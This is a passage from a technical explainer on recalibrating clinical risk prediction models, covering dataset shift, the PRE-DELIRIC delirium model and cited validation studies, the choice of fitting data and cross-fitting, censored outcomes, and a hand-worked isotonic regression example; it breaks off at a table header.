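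In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings that the model uses as inputs. A model that detects strokes on brain scans may be moved from a general hospital to a stroke centre, where more patients have had a stroke. Strokes look the same on the scans, so the AUROC does not change, but the predicted risks are too low because of the prevalence shift described above.

In prognosis, the predictors usually influence the outcome rather than result from it. For example, a model may use age and diabetes to predict whether a patient will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Nearly everyone in a diabetes clinic has diabetes, but a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk there as in general practice. The model therefore stays calibrated, but its AUROC changes because the patients in the clinic are more alike.

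Sometimes a predictor neither causes the outcome nor results from it. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, and a change in the number of smokers can affect both discrimination and calibration.

Van Amsterdam simulated three settings. For the prognostic model, each patient's true risk was drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1, and the model's only input was the log-odds of that risk. For the diagnostic model, Van Amsterdam first assigned each patient's disease status, then drew one measurement from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest. The AUROCs and true risks below follow from these settings.

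| | Screening | General practice | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prognosis: beta distribution | 2, 20 | 5, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Average risk | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| True risk where a model built in screening states 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Diagnosis: prevalence | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| True risk where a model built in screening states 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% |

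In the prognostic example, patients in general practice and in hospital have the same average risk, but risk varies less among the hospital patients. This difference alone lowers the AUROC from 0.65 in general practice to 0.61 in hospital.

Van Amsterdam tested the argument on real models, using a published review of cardiovascular prediction models. The review had usable AUROCs for 342 models, each from the original study and at least one later test on other patients, with 1,170 later tests in all. The outcome was the relative change in the part of the AUROC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 counts as a loss of one third. If the argument is right, this change should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Its variance was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1).

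This support is weaker than the ratio suggests because only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, with 16 later tests between them, so a few unusual diagnostic models could have changed the result. The review also had no figures on calibration, which leaves half of the argument untested. Van Amsterdam adds that it may be too crude to treat prognostic models as causal and diagnostic models as anti-causal. Many diagnostic models include risk factors such as age, which the disease does not cause. Reviews of diagnostic models also find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, although they should stay the same if the argument is right.

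### Why models of future events drift anyway

Hospital risk models mostly predict future events, such as death or kidney injury. Van Amsterdam's argument implies that a change in case mix should affect how well these models rank patients by risk, but not their calibration. Real models tend to do the opposite. The Veterans Affairs models of kidney injury kept their AUROCs but came to overestimate risk, and so did EuroSCORE for deaths after heart surgery.

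Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern more widely in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, which covered 15 clinical studies of models over time, nearly all involving intensive care, surgical or other hospital patients. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, but discrimination declined in only 3 of the 12 that measured it, and those 3 all used data from the same Boston hospital. The review included only studies that had tried some remedy for drift, so it probably overstates how often calibration fails, but this is less likely to explain why discrimination declined so much less often.

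Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. They used some groups of patients to build models that predict the cancer's return, and tested the models on other groups. Calibration tended to be worse the more two groups differed, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Their measure of difference combined patients' characteristics with their outcomes, so it cannot show which of the two worsened calibration. They suggest differing standards of care and factors that no model included, such as tumour genetics, as possible causes.

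These findings do not refute van Amsterdam's theorem, because its conditions are strict. One is that the link between inputs and outcome stays the same, and better treatment changes that link. If a new drug cuts every patient's odds of death by a fifth, a model fitted before the drug arrived will overestimate risk but rank patients as well as before. On a calibration plot, this looks the same as a prevalence shift, even though the patients have not changed.

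Unmeasured severity also changes the relationship between the model's inputs and risk. Suppose a referral centre receives the sickest patients of every age, and the inputs include age but not severity. Two patients with identical inputs, one at the referral centre and one at another hospital, then have different risks.

The other main condition is that the model gives the right risk for every combination of inputs, which is stricter than having a calibration curve on the diagonal. For example, a model might give a 10% risk to a group of men and women when the men's true risk is 15% and the women's is 5%. With equal numbers of each, the group's observed risk is 10%, so its point on the curve lies on the diagonal. On a ward where 80% of the group are men, the observed risk is 13%, even though the risks for men and for women are the same as before.

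To stay calibrated in a new setting, a model also needs inputs that are causes of the outcome. A network that predicts death in hospital uses heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results, many of which are effects of the illness that may kill the patient. Van Amsterdam concludes that any model with such inputs probably needs recalibration in each new setting.

The argument is most useful for showing what would happen if only the patients changed. If a prognostic model keeps its AUROC but loses its calibration, something other than the mix of patients has probably changed, such as treatment or how staff record the outcome.

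### Changes in care, measurement and definitions

Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, sort the causes of dataset shift into three overlapping groups. The first covers characteristics of the patients, such as their age or how ill they are. The second covers how a hospital selects, treats and measures its patients, and the third covers what the recorded terms mean.

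They illustrate the second group with an invented sepsis model that fails at a new hospital. Because the inputs there have a different distribution, the investigators try a standard remedy, giving more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The solution is to adjust the readings. An ordinary change in the patients could have produced the same difference in the data.

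*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which researchers looked for the reason a model was miscalibrated. Most of the models are not neural networks, but the same causes affect networks in the same way. In one case, a model of seven-year risk of heart disease, diabetes and related conditions overestimated risk in an Australian study. Its developers had used data from 1989 to 2005, while the Australian data came from 2004 to 2012, when more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs. The two datasets also defined cardiovascular disease differently. Either difference could explain an overestimate, and the calibration curve alone cannot show how much each contributed.

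A prostate cancer model, by contrast, underestimated risk, perhaps because doctors had moved from taking six tissue samples to twelve, which finds more cancers, and because pathologists had begun to grade more tumours as serious. Its developers had also recorded family history for everyone in a screening trial. In ordinary clinical records, doctors may note a relative's cancer only if it was aggressive, so a recorded family history can mean a higher risk there than in the trial.

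Definitions can change abruptly. The move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria changed which patients count as having sepsis, so a model fitted to the old label predicts an outcome that the hospital no longer records. Until April 2020, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code in the International Classification of Diseases, and hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or respiratory failure. A scanner software update can shift a network's inputs just as suddenly.

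### The delirium model

PRE-DELIRIC estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care will develop delirium, a state of acute confusion. It is a logistic regression with ten inputs from the first 24 hours, including age, severity of illness, infection and the use of sedatives. Dutch researchers developed it, and its AUROC in the Netherlands was 0.85. *Recalibration of the Delirium Prediction Model for ICU Patients (PRE-DELIRIC)* (van den Boogaard, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 1,824 patients in eight intensive care units in six other countries, where its AUROC was 0.77.

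The predicted risks were much too extreme. To correct them, the researchers multiplied the model's log-odds by 0.4724 and subtracted 1.0545. This correction turns a predicted 90% into 50% and a predicted 50% into 26%, but leaves a predicted 10% at about 11%. A prevalence shift cannot cause this pattern, because such a shift changes everyone's odds by the same factor.

Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this model's error to differences in admission policies and in treatment, especially sedation. This is plausible because the original model multiplies the odds of delirium by 4 for any use of certain sedatives on the first day. If a unit briefly sedates nearly everyone, sedation no longer identifies the patients at highest risk, and the model raises the odds for too many people. In Brisbane, 82% of patients received sedatives and 13% developed delirium, compared with 16% and 27% in Berlin.

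Van den Boogaard and colleagues say only that such policies might explain the differences between the units, and they did not collect data on the reasons or on how long the sedation lasted. The Dutch version had already overestimated risk slightly in the Netherlands, which policies in other countries cannot explain. The study's breakdown by hospital also shows poor agreement between Brisbane's nurses and an expert assessor, at 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of the delirium that was predicted but not recorded in Brisbane may therefore have gone undiagnosed.

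A later study makes it less likely that the error had a separate local cause in each unit. Papadopoulou, Cowan and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of PREdiction of DELIRium in ICu patients (PRE-DELIRIC) model*, ran both versions of the model on 3,312 patients treated in Cambridge between 2017 and 2021. The original version had a slope of 0.42 and a joint intercept of −1.30, close to the 0.47 and −1.05 of the earlier correction. A similar error at a ninth hospital suggests a cause in the original model or in Dutch practice.

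Sedation still matters for calibration. The recalibrated version had a slope of 0.91 in Cambridge but underestimated risk for patients with predictions between 20% and 60%. About 33% of the Cambridge patients developed delirium, compared with 20% in the study that produced the correction. The rate was 50% among patients who had received sedatives and 13% among the rest. Within the sedated group, the AUROC was only 0.60, and the model again underestimated risk for most patients in the middle of the range.

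The Cambridge data also show how much the definition of an input can affect its values. One input is the dose of morphine, but the unit mostly uses other opioids. When the researchers converted all opioids to equivalent doses of morphine, 52.7% of patients fell into the highest category, compared with 0.8% when they counted only morphine.

### From pattern to cause

A calibration curve alone seldom shows why the risk estimates are wrong, but together with the AUROC and the developers' own results, it rules out many causes. Hospitals can usually get the information for each check below from their own records or from the developers. Recalibration is the wrong remedy for some causes, so the checks should come before any correction.

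| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks too high for everyone, also on the developers' test patients | Balanced or weighted training without a later correction | Ask for the event rate and weights used in training, and see whether the formula gives the observed intercept |
| Slope well below 1, also on the developers' test patients | Overfitting | Compare the slope on the training patients with the slope on patients held out of training |
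| AUROC steady, slope near 1, intercept wrong only at the new hospital, diagnostic model | Prevalence shift | Calculate the intercept from the two prevalences, and check that a fixed cut-off catches the same share of patients with the disease at both hospitals |
| AUROC steady, slope near 1, risks increasingly too high over the years, prognostic model | Better treatment or a falling event rate | Compare outcomes in different years for patients with the same inputs, and match the change to the dates of new treatments |
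| AUROC lower, calibration still good | Patients more alike than before | Compare the spread of predicted risks at the two hospitals |
| Slope well below 1 only at the new hospital | An input that means something different there, such as sedation | Draw separate calibration curves for patients with and without that input |
| Risks too low for patients who arrive by one route, such as referral | Severity that the model does not measure | Compare outcomes by route of admission for patients with the same predicted risk |
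| Sudden change on a particular date | New equipment, software, coding or definition of the outcome | Compare each input and the outcome rate before and after that date, and measure some patients with both the old and the new method |

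## Choosing the patients on whom to fit the correction

An analyst fits a recalibration function to patients whose scores and outcomes are known, and the function can correct only the errors that appear in those patients. The patients may come from the training data, the validation split or the hospital that will use the model.

### Why the training patients are unsuitable

Because of overfitting, a network's predicted risks match outcomes better in its training patients than in other patients. For example, if 90 of 100 training patients given a risk of 90% died, but only 70 of 100 new patients with the same score died, a correction fitted to the training patients would leave the 90% unchanged. If the network scored every training patient who died above every one who survived, isotonic regression fitted to them would make the predictions worse, giving 0% to everyone below some score and 100%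 to everyone above it.

Isotonic regression always looks calibrated on the patients used to fit it, because it gives each run of neighbouring scores the outcome frequency observed in that run. In *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026), a statistical test on separate data still rejected the calibration of three of six models after isotonic regression on the learning data. The correction helped, but some models had ranked the learning cases in an order that did not hold for new ones.

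### When the validation split has already been used

The validation split is a much better place to fit a correction because the network's weights are never fitted to it. But developers usually use it for other decisions first. In early stopping, they test the network on the validation split after each pass through the training data and keep the version that did best. Part of that version's lead is luck with those patients. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving model updates, notes that a validation score is unbiased for a single model fixed in advance, but too optimistic for a model chosen because it had the highest score. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) adds that each decision based on the same held-out data passes information about those data into the model, whatever the sample size.

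If the chosen version of the model separates the validation patients slightly better than it separates others, a correction fitted on the validation patients leaves other patients' risks too extreme, because the scores are less informative for them.

Fitting the correction on the patients used for early stopping seems to do little harm in practice. Early stopping of the Boston intensive care model used the validation split to choose among at most 80 versions of each network, whereas training adjusted 223,121 weights. After Uddin and colleagues reused the split for Platt scaling, the calibration slopes on other Boston patients were only slightly below 1. Reuse would push the slopes below 1, but chance could too, since the split contained only 399 deaths.

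A second study, *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Ozek, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), reused its validation patients more heavily. It trained networks to recognise a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and used one validation set for early stopping, tuning, choosing the alert threshold and fitting Platt scaling. The AUROC was 0.880 on those patients and 0.878 at other sites, so the reuse had barely inflated the AUROC on the validation set.

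The measure used for early stopping also matters. Ozek and colleagues stopped when the validation loss no longer improved, and this loss depends on both ranking and calibration. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that ranking and calibration are best at different points in training, so stopping on the loss optimizes neither. They propose stopping when the network best separates the outcomes and correcting calibration afterwards. Uddin and colleagues similarly stopped on the AUROC.

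### Cross-fitting for small data sets

The cleanest approach is to reserve a separate group of patients for fitting the correction, but a small data set may not have enough to spare. Cross-fitting uses every patient for both fitting and checking, though never in the same round. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to divide the data into five parts, or folds, fit the correction on four, apply it to the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been held out once.

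With 600 patients and 60 deaths, each round of five-fold cross-validation fits the correction to about 48 deaths, while splitting the patients in half would leave 30 for fitting. After five rounds, every patient has a corrected risk from a function fitted without that patient's outcome, so the analyst can draw the calibration curve from all 600. The analyst then fits the final function to everyone.

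*Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement* (2026) compared three ways of using 200 labelled samples for a correction that included a flexible tree-based model. Fitting and evaluating that model on the same samples gave an average expected calibration error of 0.332 over 20 repetitions. Splitting the samples in half reduced the error to 0.096, and five-fold cross-fitting reduced it to 0.076. The difference between the last two is about as large as the variation between repetitions, so the main benefit came from not fitting and evaluating the model on the same samples.

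A recalibration method's score can look too good on the patients used to choose it, just as it can on the patients used to fit it. *A TyG–UHR-based machine learning model for screening lean MAFLD*, a study of fatty liver disease in thin adults, chose isotonic regression because it had the lower Brier score, 0.094, on the patients set aside for calibration. On patients not used to make that choice, its score was 0.109.

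Developers can also cross-fit the network itself. They train five networks, each on four of five folds, and collect each network's predictions for the fold left out of its training. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) used such predictions to estimate its corrections, then trained the final models on all the patients. This approach leaves no patient out of training, but it assumes that the final model makes the same errors as the five earlier ones. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) also points out that predictions pooled from several folds depend on one another in complicated ways, whereas predictions within one fold are independent once its model is fixed. Fitting a separate correction in each fold avoids this problem but leaves fewer patients for each correction.

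Analysts should assign whole patients to folds, not individual records. If records from one patient fall on both sides of a split, the correction is no longer checked only on new patients. In *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a study of deterioration in cardiac intensive care, Boulanger (2026) tested a model on 435,307 five-minute windows from only 5,049 patients. Treating the windows as independent made the AUROC confidence intervals almost four times too narrow.

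Cross-fitting draws all its folds from the same pool of patients, so a good result on one hospital's data does not show how well the correction will work at another hospital, however many folds are used.

### The validation split or local patients

A correction fitted on the validation split removes errors made in training, because those errors appear as clearly in the validation patients as in any others. It removes errors that arise at the new hospital only if that hospital resembles the old one. Between them, the ECG model and the Boston model show both outcomes. In each case, the developers fitted Platt scaling on the validation split and applied it unchanged elsewhere.

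| | ECG model | Intensive care model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients used for the correction | 3,295 from seven sites | 3,037 from one Boston hospital |
| Patients used to test it | 4,092 from three other sites | 54,696 from 205 other hospitals |
| Outcome rate, correction and test patients | 8.71% and 8.72% | 13.1% and 11.9% |
| AUROC at the original sites and elsewhere | 0.880 and 0.878 | 0.878 and 0.809 |
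| Brier score elsewhere, before and after | 0.121 and 0.061 | 0.174 and 0.088 |
| Intercept elsewhere, after | 0.02 | −0.08 |
| Slope elsewhere, after | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The ECG model's raw risks averaged 28.4% at the new sites, where 8.7% of patients had a weak heart. The intercept was −2.01 and the slope 1.06, so nearly all the error was in the overall level. The error came from training, where weak hearts made up 22.5% of the data and the developers doubled those cases and gave errors on them 1.52 times the weight. The higher prevalence, the doubling and the weighting together multiply the odds by about 9, for which the prevalence formula gives an intercept of −2.2. The validation patients had the same error, so Platt scaling fitted on them could remove it, and the average risk at the new sites fell to 8.6%.

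The new sites were also unusually similar to the old ones. Each belonged to one of the three health systems that had supplied the training data, and the same patient selection rules applied at every site. Ozek and colleagues report calibration only for the three new sites combined. The AUROC ranged from 0.836 to 0.917 across these sites, so the corrected risks may be too extreme at one site and not extreme enough at another.

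In the intensive care study, the correction also removed the error from balanced training. Even the overall level of the risks carried over well, although their spread did not. The lower death rate outside Boston would by itself give an intercept of −0.11, close to the −0.08 observed.

One likely reason is that the other hospitals recorded less. They had a coma score for 65% of stays, compared with 99% in Boston, and a lactate result for 36%, compared with 68%. The average of five networks had an AUROC of 0.852 in stays with a coma score and 0.775 in those without. A network with less information should make less extreme predictions, but we could not estimate how much less extreme from the Boston patients used to fit the correction. Stays with and without a coma score also differ in other ways, so missing scores may not be the whole explanation.

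For comparison, the same study also tested gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Its raw Brier score at the outside hospitals was 0.086, so there was little error from training to remove. Platt scaling fitted in Boston raised the score to 0.088, so it did not help those hospitals.

Isotonic regression, like Platt scaling, only estimates how often the outcome occurs at each score among the patients used to fit it. Suppose that 30% of validation patients with a score of 50% died, but that 20% of such patients die at the new hospital. Platt scaling might estimate 28% or 33%, since it has only two parameters to fit the whole curve. With enough validation patients, isotonic regression will converge to 30%, which is correct for those patients but too high for the new hospital.

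In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), isotonic regression brought the ECE of four models of chronic kidney disease to between 0.000 and 0.022 on the development data, where 62.5% of people had the disease. On a small set of Boston hospital patients, 23.7% of whom had it, the ECE was between 0.68 and 0.76. Since the models consistently overestimated risk, their average predicted risk was at least 92%. Much of the failure was due to the models and the data, since seven inputs were missing and had to be filled in, but the near-perfect calibration on the development data did not predict it.

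A model can perform differently at hospitals with the same outcome rate. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts which heart bypass patients will spend more than three days in intensive care. The share who did was 29.7% both in Boston and in a group of outside hospitals. The calibration slope was 0.973 on held-out Boston patients but 0.634 on the outside patients, and the AUROC fell from 0.774 to 0.645. Refitting an intercept and slope on the outside patients, with five-fold cross-validation, raised the calibration slope to 0.998 but left the AUROC at 0.645.

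### An isotonic correction at the same hospital, years later

Patients from different periods can differ as much as patients from different places. Boulanger's model estimates the chance that a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. It uses logistic regression to combine the outputs of three models, two of them neural networks, and then applies isotonic regression to the result. Boulanger trained the three models on admissions from 2008 to 2019 and tested two versions on admissions to the same hospital from 2020 to 2022. One version kept the logistic and isotonic regressions as fitted on the earlier patients. The other refitted both on the later patients and was tested on out-of-fold predictions.

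| Combination and isotonic step | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen on 2008–2019 | 0.817 | 0.019 | 0.0512 |
| Refitted on 2020–2022 | 0.815 | 0.000 | 0.0494 |

Refitting did not improve the ranking, but it removed almost all the measured calibration error. An ECE of 0.019 is large when only 6.0% of windows precede a deterioration. The rate was 4.4% in the earlier years. If the average prediction had stayed at that level, it would have been 1.6 percentage points too low, which could explain most of the error. The boosted-tree model alone, with its earlier correction, had an ECE of 0.018 in the later period, so the frozen combination had lost the calibration advantage it was built to provide.

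Boulanger refitted the logistic regression and the isotonic step together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. The 0.000 is also a best case, because the patients used for refitting and for testing came from the same three years, whereas a hospital will apply its correction to future patients.

### When local patients are few

Local data are the better choice if there are enough of them. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, tested this on American intensive care units. In each region, they trained a boosted-tree model at the largest hospitals to predict death in intensive care. They then corrected it with Platt scaling for three groups of smaller hospitals, fitting the corrections on patients from 2014 and testing them on patients from 2015. The figures below combine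 intercept and slope into one distance from perfect calibration. For example, a perfect intercept with a slope of 0.72 gives 0.28.

| Smaller hospitals | Correction from the largest hospitals | Correction from all hospitals pooled | Local correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast, group 1 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Northeast, group 2 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Northeast, group 3 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
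| South, group 1 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| South, group 2 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| South, group 3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

The local correction works better in five of the six groups. In the sixth, the smallest in the South, the largest hospitals' correction was already nearly right, and replacing it with one fitted on 3,242 local patients made calibration much worse. Size alone does not explain this, because the smallest group in the Northeast had only 1,158 patients and the local correction still helped. There, the largest hospitals' correction was so far off that even a rough local one was better.

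Pooling can help a small hospital, but the largest hospital in the pool tends to dominate the correction. Brown and colleagues also studied a readmission score in a Tennessee network where the main hospital supplied between 88% and 97% of the patients. The pooled correction was almost the same as the main hospital's own. Local corrections at the two rural hospitals came closer to ideal on average but varied more from year to year. Isotonic regression needs more patients than Platt scaling and can perform very poorly with too few. In *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), fitting it on 205 patients left a slope of 0.140.

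### How recent the patients should be

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting the correction on about 6 to 12 months of the hospital's own admissions, then checking calibration every quarter and refitting when it drifts past a set limit. The hospital's data team needs only predictions and outcomes to do this, not the network's weights. The 6 to 12 months is a practical suggestion, and a hospital predicting a rare outcome may need a longer period.

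Newer data do not guarantee a better correction. Ma, Jia and Zhang found in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* that a more recent model was not automatically better and that routine updating could add variability. They advise first setting aside a current sample to see what has changed, then making the simplest update that corrects it.

Advertising provides a larger test of routine refitting because outcomes arrive within hours. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) examined models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. Refitting the correction on fresh data made the probabilities worse in a third of 48 applications, often because the average error in the fresh data differed from the next day's. In the same study, a sparse sample spread over 12 hours worked almost as well as all the data from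 those hours. Hospitals change more slowly, but for the same reason, a correction fitted on one unusual month, such as the peak of an influenza season, may not suit the next month.

### Outcomes that are not yet known

The most recent patients often have missing outcomes. The palliative care network at Stanford predicts death 3 to 12 months ahead, so a patient seen last month cannot yet count as a survivor. Waiting a year for every outcome makes the correction a year out of date, but including recent patients without accounting for their missing outcomes biases it.

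Suppose 200 patients have the same score and a 20% true risk of dying within a year. Half entered the records a year ago and half six months ago.

| Entered | Patients | Died in months 1–6 | Died in months 7–12 | Alive at one year | Not yet known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 100 | 12 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| Six months ago | 100 | 12 | – | – | 88 |

Counting the 88 patients with unknown outcomes as survivors gives a risk of 32/200, or 16%. Leaving them out gives 32/112, or 29%, because the only recent patients with known outcomes are those who died early. Weighting the known outcomes corrects this bias. Everyone had six months of follow-up, so the 24 early deaths count once each. Only half had a full year, so the 8 later deaths and the 80 survivors count twice each. The weighted estimate is (24 + 16)/200, or 20%.

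Jain, Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Isotonic Survival Regression*, build this idea into isotonic regression for deep Cox models, in which a network gives each patient a risk score that raises or lowers a shared event rate over time. Their simpler method uses only patients with a recorded event, weighted by how likely they were to remain under follow-up. It therefore discards useful information about the other patients, such as the fact that someone survived for ten months.

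Their main method keeps those patients. It starts from the model's survival estimate for each patient and adjusts it wherever the observed events differ from those the model predicted. The adjusted estimates are very noisy because each rests on one person. Isotonic regression then smooths them, requiring that survival never rise over time and never be higher for a patient with a higher risk score. The adjusted estimates are right on average if either the survival model or the model of who remains under follow-up is correct.

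Jain and colleagues tested both methods on about 10,000 cancer patients and reserved 20% of them for fitting the correction. They measured calibration error (0 is perfect) over the whole survival curve. For a network that reads pathology reports, the main method reduced the error from 0.067 to 0.054, but the simpler one raised it to 0.076. For a network that uses gene activity, the main method reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.035, which may be due to chance. The patients for fitting and testing came from the same collection, so the experiment does not show how the method would do at a new hospital.

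Both methods assume that, among patients with the same inputs, the end of follow-up is unrelated to the outcome. This is reasonable when follow-up stops only because a patient arrived recently. It fails when patients move to a hospice shortly before they die and the hospital loses track of them, because those patients are sicker than others with the same inputs.

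## Fitting isotonic regression step by step

Fitting the correction is easier than choosing the patients to fit it on. A computer can fit the correction almost instantly for thousands of patients, and an analyst can fit it by hand for ten.

### The least-squares problem

Sort the patients from the lowest score to the highest, and let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be their outcomes, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. Isotonic regression finds the corrected risks r₁, r₂, …, rₙ that make

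(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)²

as small as possible, on the condition that r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ.

The condition requires that a patient with a higher score never gets a lower corrected risk. Without it, the best fit would assign a risk of 100% to everyone who died and 0% to everyone who survived, which is useless for anyone else.

The formula uses only the order of the patients' scores, not their values. The corrected risks are therefore the same whether a network's risks are all half what they should be or seven times too high in odds because of balanced training. The analyst does not need to know the shape of the error, as long as it keeps patients in order.

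Isotonic regression requires the analyst to trust the model's ranking of cases. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, state the assumption that whenever the model gives one case a higher score than another, the true risk of the first is at least as high as that of the second. No network meets this assumption for every pair of patients, but the method works better the more pairs meet it.

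Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, trained neural networks on Stanford's health records to estimate a patient's risk of an emergency admission in the next 30 days. The scores could rank patients but were not accurate probabilities, so the researchers fitted isotonic regression to turn them into risks.

### Ten patients by hand

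The usual way to fit isotonic regression is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which Ayer and four colleagues published in 1955 in a paper on estimating distributions from incomplete data. Zadrozny and Elkan first used isotonic regression to recalibrate classifiers in 2002, on support vector machines, naive Bayes models and decision trees.

The algorithm starts with each patient in a separate block, whose value is the patient's outcome. It then goes through the blocks from the lowest score to the highest. Whenever a block has a lower value than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and sets the merged block's value to the share of its patients who died. It then compares the merged block with the one before it, and merges again if the merged block's value is lower.

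Here are ten invented patients, five of whom died.

| Patient | Score | Outcome | After merging 3 and 4 | After adding 5 | After merging 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 25% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
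| 9 | 70% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patients 1 and 2 survived and patient 3 died, so the values rise from 0 to 1 and no merge is needed. Patient 4 survived despite having a higher score than patient 3, so the values fall from 1 to 0, and the algorithm merges the two patients into a block with a value of 1/2. Patient 5 also survived, and 0 is below 1/2, so patient 5 joins the block, which now has one death among three patients and a value of 1/3. The block before it has a value of 0, so no further merge is needed at this step.

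Patient 6 died and starts a new block with a value of 1. Patient 7 survived, so their blocks merge at 1/2, which is still above the previous block's 1/3. Patients 8, 9 and 10 all died. The final risks are 0 for the first two patients, 1/3 for the next three, 1/2 for patients 6 and 7, and 1 for the last three.

A merge sometimes causes another one further down. If patients 8 and 9 had survived, they would join patients 6 and 7 in a block with one death among four patients, or 1/4. This is below the 1/3 of patients 3 to 5, so the algorithm would merge all seven patients into one block with a value of 2/7.

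Merging patients 3 and 4 minimizes the squared error. If a solution gave patient 4 a higher risk than patient 3, raising patient 3's risk slightly would bring it closer to the outcome of 1 without breaking the order, so that solution could not be the best. The two patients must therefore share a risk r. Their combined squared error is (1 − r)² + r², which is smallest at r = 1/2, the share who died. The same argument applies to whole blocks.

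Each merge removes one block, so n patients need at most n − 1 merges. After sorting, the computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of patients.

### What holds on the fitting patients

Isotonic regression is always perfectly calibrated on the patients used to fit it. Here, one of the three patients with a risk of 1/3 died, as did one of the two with a risk of 1/2. The fitted risks add up to five, the number of deaths, whereas the original scores added up to four.

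Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel prove that any function perfectly calibrated on the cases used to fit it must divide them into groups and assign each group its average outcome. A decision tree does this too, but the analyst has to decide how large to grow it. Isotonic regression doesn't require that choice, because the groups are determined by the data and the requirement that predictions never decrease as the model's score increases.

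Isotonic regression also has the lowest squared error on the fitting patients of any never-decreasing function of the scores. Leaving the scores unchanged is one such function, so the Brier score on those patients can't get worse. Here it falls from 0.168 to 0.117.

The observed death rate in a block minimises log loss as well as squared error. Log loss averages −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A patient who died after receiving a risk of 20% contributes −ln(0.2), or 1.61. In the example, isotonic regression lowers the average from 0.499 to 0.330. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) cites a textbook proof from 1988 that covers these and many related measures.

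The correction also improves the ranking. The ten patients form 25 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The original scores order 21 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.84. The correction turns three of the four wrong pairs into ties, each of which counts as half a correct pair, so the AUROC rises to 22.5 out of 25, or 0.90. The fourth pair, patient 3, who died, and patient 7, who survived, stays in the wrong order because the two are in different blocks.

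### Why the ROC curve becomes its convex hull

The ROC curve, whose area is the AUROC, plots the share of deaths above each possible cut-off against the share of survivors above it. Its convex hull is the line a string would follow if pulled tight over the top of the curve, bridging every dent. Berta and colleagues prove that isotonic regression turns the ROC curve of the patients used for fitting into this hull. Other researchers had noticed the link in 2007.

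The proof uses a second plot, with the number of patients so far on the horizontal axis and the number of deaths so far on the vertical axis, counting patients from the lowest score to the highest. For the ten patients, the deaths so far are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A string pulled tight underneath these points bends at 2, 5 and 7 patients. The slope of each straight section is the number of deaths per patient in that section, which is the isotonic risk for those patients.

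| Patients below the cut-off | Deaths among them | Slope up to the next row | Survivors above the cut-off | Deaths above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
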